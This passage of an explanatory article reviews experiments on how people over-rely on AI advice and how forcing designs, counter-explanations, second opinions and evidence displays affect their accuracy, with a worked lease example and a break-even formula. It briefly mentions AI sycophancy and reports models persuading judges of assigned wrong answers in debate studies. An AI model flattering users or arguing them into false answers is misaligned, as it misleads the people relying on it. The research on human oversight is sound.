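- In one, they made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
- In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

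Some people answered without AI. The table shows how often people correctly chose the ingredient to replace. The row for right advice is approximate, because it comes from the other two rows and the AI's accuracy of 75%.

| | No AI | Advice shown straight away | Designs that forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
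| Questions where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices. People chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. But they still did much worse than people without AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed because they apparently did worse when the AI was right.

The full task, which included choosing the best replacement, was much harder. When the AI was wrong, people completed the task correctly 3% of the time if they saw the advice straight away and 9% with the forcing designs, compared with 18% without AI. People who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% with the forcing designs. Others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, although both groups got clearly better at choosing the ingredient to replace.

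Buçinca and colleagues did not ask people to look for evidence against the advice in any of their forcing designs. They expected people who had to wait 30 seconds to form their own idea and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it, which is a search for agreement. People who never clicked the button may have avoided the AI's mistakes because they never saw them. In medicine, one cognitive forcing function requires doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test it.

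Their task would be well suited to testing it. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. A checker could therefore have found the error by looking for a food in the photo that wasn't on the list, but not by confirming that each listed food was in the photo.

To measure the effect of telling people to look for errors, researchers could ask one group to look for missing foods and another to confirm the listed ones, and give both groups the same amount of time. Buçinca and colleagues' designs don't separate the effect of looking for errors from the effect of thinking for longer, but this one would. Recchia and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the instruction either, because it helped participants by giving them research questions from GPT-4, many of which were poor.

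People may also choose not to use a method that helps them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

### A four-step check

The experiments suggest that a useful instruction should give people something specific to look for. For example, it could tell them to ask, "If this answer were wrong, what would I find, and where?" Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot her 30-page lease and asks whether she may keep a dog. The chatbot says yes, states that the lease doesn't restrict pets, quotes a clause about her right to enjoy the flat, and mentions the size of her deposit. She can use the error-finding question to check this answer in four steps.

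1. **Name the claim that matters most.** This is that nothing in the lease stops her from keeping a dog. The size of the deposit is easier to check, but it makes no difference to the answer.
2. **Say what she would find if it were false.** There would be a clause about animals, either in the lease or in separate building rules that it tells her to follow.
3. **Decide what will count as a failure.** She writes down that any restriction on animals will count unless it clearly allows dogs. If she can't get hold of the building rules, she hasn't finished the check.
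4. **Look there first.** She searches the lease for "animal", "pet" and "dog", and then reads the building rules. Only after that does she read the clause the chatbot quoted.

The third step matters because results are often unclear. Suppose she finds a ban on "unsuitable animals". If she wants a dog, she could easily decide that dogs are suitable and count the check as a pass. But suppose such clauses appear in 15% of leases when the chatbot's answer is right and 40% when it is wrong. If she was 75% sure of the answer before, she should now be only 53% sure. She is more likely to ask the landlord if she decided beforehand that such a clause would count as a failure.

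As a whole, this procedure is untested, and some of its steps have more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the claim that matters most | Only reasoned | Some of the research questions GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues' participants concerned details that could not settle the answer |
| Say what you would find if it were false | Related instructions tested, but not on AI answers | Thinking in opposites helped people find Wason's rule, and giving reasons against a price reduced anchoring |
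| Decide what will count as a failure | Only reasoned | Lord and colleagues reduced bias by asking people how they would have judged the opposite result, but this did not involve setting a standard in advance |
| Look there first | Seeking refutation tested on rule-discovery puzzles, with mixed results; looking there first only reasoned | People with instructions to disconfirm chose different tests but did not always find more rules |

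The second step is probably the hardest, because it takes some knowledge of the subject. The tenant can guess that a ban on dogs would be in a clause about animals, but she may have no idea what would count against a chatbot's claim about surgery or evidence law. She could ask a chatbot where an error would show up, but Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that its answer may not help. When she doesn't know what she would find if the claim were wrong, she should ask someone who does.

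## Does it help when the system presents the case against its own answer?

Someone who doesn't know what would count against an AI's answer could ask the system for objections, or its designers could have it give them automatically. In experiments, people who see objections usually reject more of the AI's wrong answers, but they often reject more of its right ones too. Whether they become more accurate depends largely on how often the AI is right and whether the objections appear mainly when it is wrong.

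### Arguments for both answers

Before their experiment with web research, Recchia and colleagues ran one in which 192 people could question a chatbot but were not supposed to look anything up. Each person received four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They gave their own guess and said how likely it was to be right. Then they talked to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes per question, and gave a final answer.

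The researchers had put the same questions to GPT-3.5 beforehand, and chose them so that it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half of the participants also read two arguments by a language model before the conversation, one for each answer. (The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote them.)

| | Read both arguments | Read neither |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 73% | 69% |
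| Average change in log-odds towards GPT-3.5's answer | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Across both groups, accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. Accepting all of GPT-3.5's original answers would have given 75%. The four-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The arguments did make people more cautious. A change of 1.60 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about five, which would take someone from 50% to 83% sure of GPT-3.5's answer. A change of 1.07 multiplies the odds by about three, which would take the same person from 50% to only 74%.

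Caution is useful only if people are cautious mainly about wrong answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. The planned test showed no sign that the arguments made people better at moving towards right answers and away from wrong ones. But in an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate when GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong, and apparently no less accurate when it was right. GPT-3.5 was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if accuracy on the rest was unchanged, a four-point gain overall would mean a gain of about 16 points on those questions. That would be a large benefit, but each person saw only one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and the finding needs repeating in an experiment designed to test it.

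People who read both arguments had worse Brier scores, which measure how far their stated probabilities were from the truth. Recchia and colleagues think this is because the other group trusted GPT-3.5 more and GPT-3.5 was usually right. Those who read both arguments were less sure even when they had good reason to be sure. With a less accurate model, the same caution might have improved their scores.

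### How people overcame a wrong answer

When GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong, participants still ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38%). Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when GPT-3.5 had been right, so they also rejected many correct answers.

The researchers read all 72 conversations, along with the participants' notes:

| What happened | Conversations |
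|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from different questions, or both | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time and did not clearly contradict itself | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant asked an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

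So in 40 cases, or about a fifth of the wrong answers, questioning the chatbot seems to have exposed the problem. The instructions had suggested asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, or clearing the conversation and presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question. If GPT-3.5 answered "true" to both, at least one of its replies had to be wrong.

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one. The researchers also examined only conversations that ended well. Some participants who gave up a right answer may have done it after finding a contradiction, and without those conversations we can't tell how well contradictions separate right answers from wrong ones. Looking for contradictions also can't expose a system whose wrong answers agree with each other.

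Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. With one participant's long conversations as the example, it scored 84.9%, compared with 75% when asked directly. They attribute the gain to the length of the exchanges, which gave the model more chances to revise its answer, and not to any clever test of its claims. Newer models that reason at length before answering may already get much of that benefit.

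### The cost of rejecting right answers

A simple formula shows why catching more errors may not make people more accurate. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that anyone who rejects the AI's answer chooses the other one. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. An intervention raises the share of wrong answers that people reject by *g*, and the share of right answers that they reject by *l*. Then:

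change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

The first part is what people gain by rejecting wrong answers, and the second is what they lose by rejecting right ones. The intervention helps only if *g* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*) times *l*.

| AI accuracy | How many times larger than *l* must *g* be? | Largest *l* that would break even if *g* were 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 points |
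| 75% | 3 | 33 points |
| 90% | 9 | 11 points |
| 95% | 19 | 5 points |

When an AI system is right 95% of the time, an intervention that made people reject every wrong answer instead of accepting every one would still lower their overall accuracy if it also made them reject 6% of the right answers. So as AI systems improve, a warning that once helped can start to make people less accurate, even if they respond to it as before.

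With more than two options, the requirement is stricter, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. If only half of the people who reject a wrong answer find the right one, *g* must be more than six times *l* at 75% accuracy.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. With a dangerous combination of medicines, accepting a wrong answer might be 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one. In that case, *g* only has to be larger than *l*, even at 95% accuracy.

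### Second opinions

An experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) provides the numbers for this calculation. In it, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdicts of an AI model trained on such reviews, which were right for 15 of the 20. Some also saw the verdict of another person who had judged the reviews earlier without AI.

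When that person usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted 12.0 points fewer of its wrong verdicts but also rejected 6.1 points more of its right ones. By the formula, accuracy should fall by about 1.6 points (0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 ≈ −1.6). The researchers found no significant change in accuracy. At these rates, second opinions would have raised accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 66% of the time.

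Part of the problem was that the second opinions were often wrong. The people who agreed with the AI most often were right on about 72% of the reviews. They disagreed with an average of 2.7 of the AI's 15 right verdicts and 2.0 of its five wrong ones, so more than half of their objections were mistaken. Those who agreed with it least often were right on only 42%, which is worse than chance.

An objection to the AI's verdict swayed participants nearly as much when it was wrong as when it was right. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant who saw no second opinions accepted 87% of the AI's right verdicts and 79% of its wrong ones. When one of the better judges disagreed with the AI, these figures fell to 67% and 55%.

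This result may reflect the participants' lack of effort more than the effect of second opinions. The 20 reviews were each at least 280 words long, well over 5,000 words in total, but the typical participant finished the whole experiment in just under three minutes. Most people can't have read the reviews properly. Someone who won't look at the evidence can only go by how many opinions agree, so a second opinion counts against the AI's answer without prompting them to check it.

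In another experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a different AI model. Telling them this made little difference, but how often the two opinions disagreed did matter.

### Objections on request

If people could tell when an answer was doubtful, they could ask for an objection only then. Lu and colleagues tested this with 336 new participants, some of whom could click a button to see another person's verdict. Only about a third of those with the button ever used it. Those who did clicked it 51% of the time when the AI was wrong and 47% when it was right, where the other person usually agreed with the AI. The difference could be due to chance.

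The 31 people who used the button in that group accepted 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button. They did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could also be chance. This is close to what an objection should do, but the comparison is weak, because matching people on things such as age, education and a short reasoning test can't rule out that those who clicked were more careful to begin with. Taken together, people who had the button, whether or not they used it, rejected more right verdicts than the group without it.

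### Objections for people who trust the AI too much

A system could also decide for itself when to present the case against its answer, for example when the user's trust is high. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 questions each with a simulated AI. After every question, people learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One task used school science questions with two options, and in the other, doctors chose between four diagnoses. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

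Whenever their trust was above 8, some participants saw a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written these in advance, with instructions not to reject the answer completely. Other participants saw one on every question, and others saw none. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

The analysis covered questions where people had first disagreed with the AI. Counter-explanations shown when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing them on every question helped less. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people who saw them on every question did worse than those who never saw them, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that appears every time.

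An objection is more likely to help when something already suggests that the answer is wrong, such as the person disagreeing with it. The well-calibrated version of the simulated AI was right on 71% of the science questions, and people without help were right on 67%. If their mistakes were independent, then out of 100 questions, the AI would be right and the person wrong on about 23, and the reverse on about 19. So when they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 55% of the time, and *g* would have to be just 1.2 times *l*, compared with 2.4 times across all questions.

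But the comparison is weakened because people's trust changed during the experiment. Someone who had seen several counter-explanations may have stopped trusting the AI, leaving a different mix of people in the high-trust group. A ten-second pause at moments of high trust, with no reasons given, also reduced overreliance. Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from slowing people down, as in the earlier experiments on cognitive forcing.

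Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the idea with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1, with two groups of 30 people. The model worked through each science question ten times, and its most common answer became its recommendation. If the person's trust was high and any of the ten attempts had reached the other answer, the system showed the reasoning from one such attempt. When trust was high, overreliance was 42%, compared with 56% for people who saw no explanations.

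This is a sensible way to produce objections, because people saw one only when the model's ten attempts disagreed, which is when its answer is more likely to be wrong. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues' participants saw a case against every answer, regardless of the model's confidence.

The system needed people to report their trust after every question. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from records such as how often the AI had been right, they could not reliably detect when it was too high. In ordinary use, people also rarely learn immediately whether an answer was right.

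### When the explanation argues against the person

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied explanations that name an alternative without making a case for it. The explanations compared the AI's choice with one that people would probably make. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. They read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the system recommended pilates because it does more for flexibility.

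The analysis included 628 people. The simulated AI was right on about 71% of the tasks, and GPT-4 wrote its explanations. When the AI was wrong, 58% of answers followed its advice, whether people saw this comparison or an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. In these cases, people who saw the AI's advice chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI.

This is unsurprising given the design. When the AI chose the wrong exercise, the alternative was also wrong, and usually worse, so the explanation gave people reasons to prefer one wrong exercise to another and never mentioned the right one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the alternative is better than the AI's choice.

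In another version, people chose an exercise first, and the system then explained why its choice was better than theirs. Overreliance was 59%. Earlier research had found that people who decide first are less likely to follow wrong advice, but here the criticism of their choice may have cancelled that benefit, because when the person was right and the AI was wrong, the system gave them reasons to abandon the right answer.

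The comparisons did help people learn. On later tasks without AI, those who had seen the likely human choice next to the AI's got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations. Knowing more about a subject may help people check future answers, but that is a different benefit from catching an error in the current one.

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, tried to have people and an AI challenge each other's judgments. Participants predicted applicants' chances of getting into graduate school. The person and the AI each estimated how much different factors, such as grades or research ability, affected the result, instead of the person just accepting or rejecting a single prediction. The person then discussed the factors on which the estimates differed with a language model connected to a separate prediction model, and either side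 could revise its estimates.

This led to more accurate decisions and more appropriate reliance than an ordinary AI assistant with explanations. The discussion also directed people to a particular disagreement, which is easier to check than a whole prediction. But the researchers deliberately picked cases on which people and the AI were each right only about 50% to 55% of the time. With two choices and an AI that accurate, the required *g* is at most about 1.2 times *l*, so almost any intervention that makes people slightly better at telling right from wrong will help. Ma and colleagues say that deliberation may be unnecessary when one side is very good at the task.

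An AI that can change its mind may also give way through sycophancy, even when the person hasn't found a real mistake.

### Evidence for both sides without a recommendation

A system can show people the evidence instead of arguing with them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each to fact-check with the language model Qwen2.5. People saw the model's verdict on each claim (true or false) and its level of certainty, and could open the two documents it had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents.

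A large majority of participants named the documents as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This could mean that the people most at risk of accepting a wrong verdict were the least likely to check the documents behind it. But finding a document useful doesn't show that someone used it to find an error. Participants also chose between using the prediction and doing more research, so they lost only time if they rejected a right verdict, and the break-even formula does not apply.

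Perhaps more important, Warren and colleagues noticed in an early trial that people asked to judge the claims themselves, without a time limit, often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the task to draw attention back to the AI, but the original behaviour was arguably better for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed building systems around that behaviour. His approach, *evaluative AI*, shows evidence for and against each option without recommending one. If a patient asked whether two medicines were safe together, the system would show her the evidence that they are safe and the evidence that they are dangerous, and leave the conclusion to her. She would have no system answer to anchor on or confirm, though she could still try to confirm her own first thought.

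The research closest to testing this has mostly looked at how people think and feel. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought more analytically when an AI gave explanations without a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues mention an interactive version of Miller's proposal in which people tried out their own ideas and saw which evidence fitted. People seem to have found this more pleasant than being criticized after making a decision. Neither result shows that people made fewer mistakes.

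Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2023 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a language model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This led people to rely less on the model's predictions when they were wrong. Whether it made people more accurate overall also depends on how many correct predictions they rejected.

Leaving out the recommendation can lead to more wrong decisions. If the AI would have been right 95% of the time, people who weigh the evidence themselves must be right just as often to match it, which is unlikely for a patient comparing technical documents about medicines. Evidence for both sides, like any balanced answer, can also make a settled question look open.

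### Is the truth easier to argue for?

All of these methods work better if a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. Researchers who study debates between AI models hope it is, because a false claim should eventually conflict with some fact the other side can point out. In one of two relevant 2024 studies described by Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues had language models argue for answers the researchers had chosen, half of them wrong. When only one side argued, stronger models persuaded the judges more often, and the judges became less accurate.

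Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and let the model being judged choose which answer to argue for. Adding an opponent to argue the other side did not consistently help the judges overall. It helped when the model was wrong and hurt when it was right, the same trade-off that Lu and colleagues found in people.

A chatbot can argue against almost any answer. If a patient asks why Paxlovid and verapamil might not be safe together, it could reply that the combination may lower blood pressure too far, which she can look up. If she asks the same about two drugs with no known interaction, it could still reply that everyone reacts differently and that some effects may be unknown. A pharmacist would see that only the first reply contains a real objection. The patient may find both equally worrying, in which case the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change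 her mind.

An objection can still be useful if the person treats it as a reason to check the answer rather than reject it. In an invented example, an AI answers 400 two-choice questions and gets 300 right. The person asks for an objection to each answer and finds it convincing for 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 300 right ones. She can look up doubtful points in the good reference work from the earlier example, where right answers pass the check 90% of the time and wrong answers pass 20% of the time.

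| What she does | Answers she looks up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 75% |
| Rejects an answer whenever the objection convinces her | 0 | 67.5% |
| Looks up an answer when the objection convinces her, and rejects it if it fails | 150 | 85% |
| Looks up every answer, and rejects those that fail | 400 | 87.5% |

The same objections lower her accuracy when she acts on them directly, but raise it by ten points when she uses them only to decide what to look up. The calculation assumes that the reference work is no more likely to be wrong about the answers with convincing objections than about the others. She also needs a source that doesn't depend on the AI, which Recchia and colleagues' 192 participants did not have.
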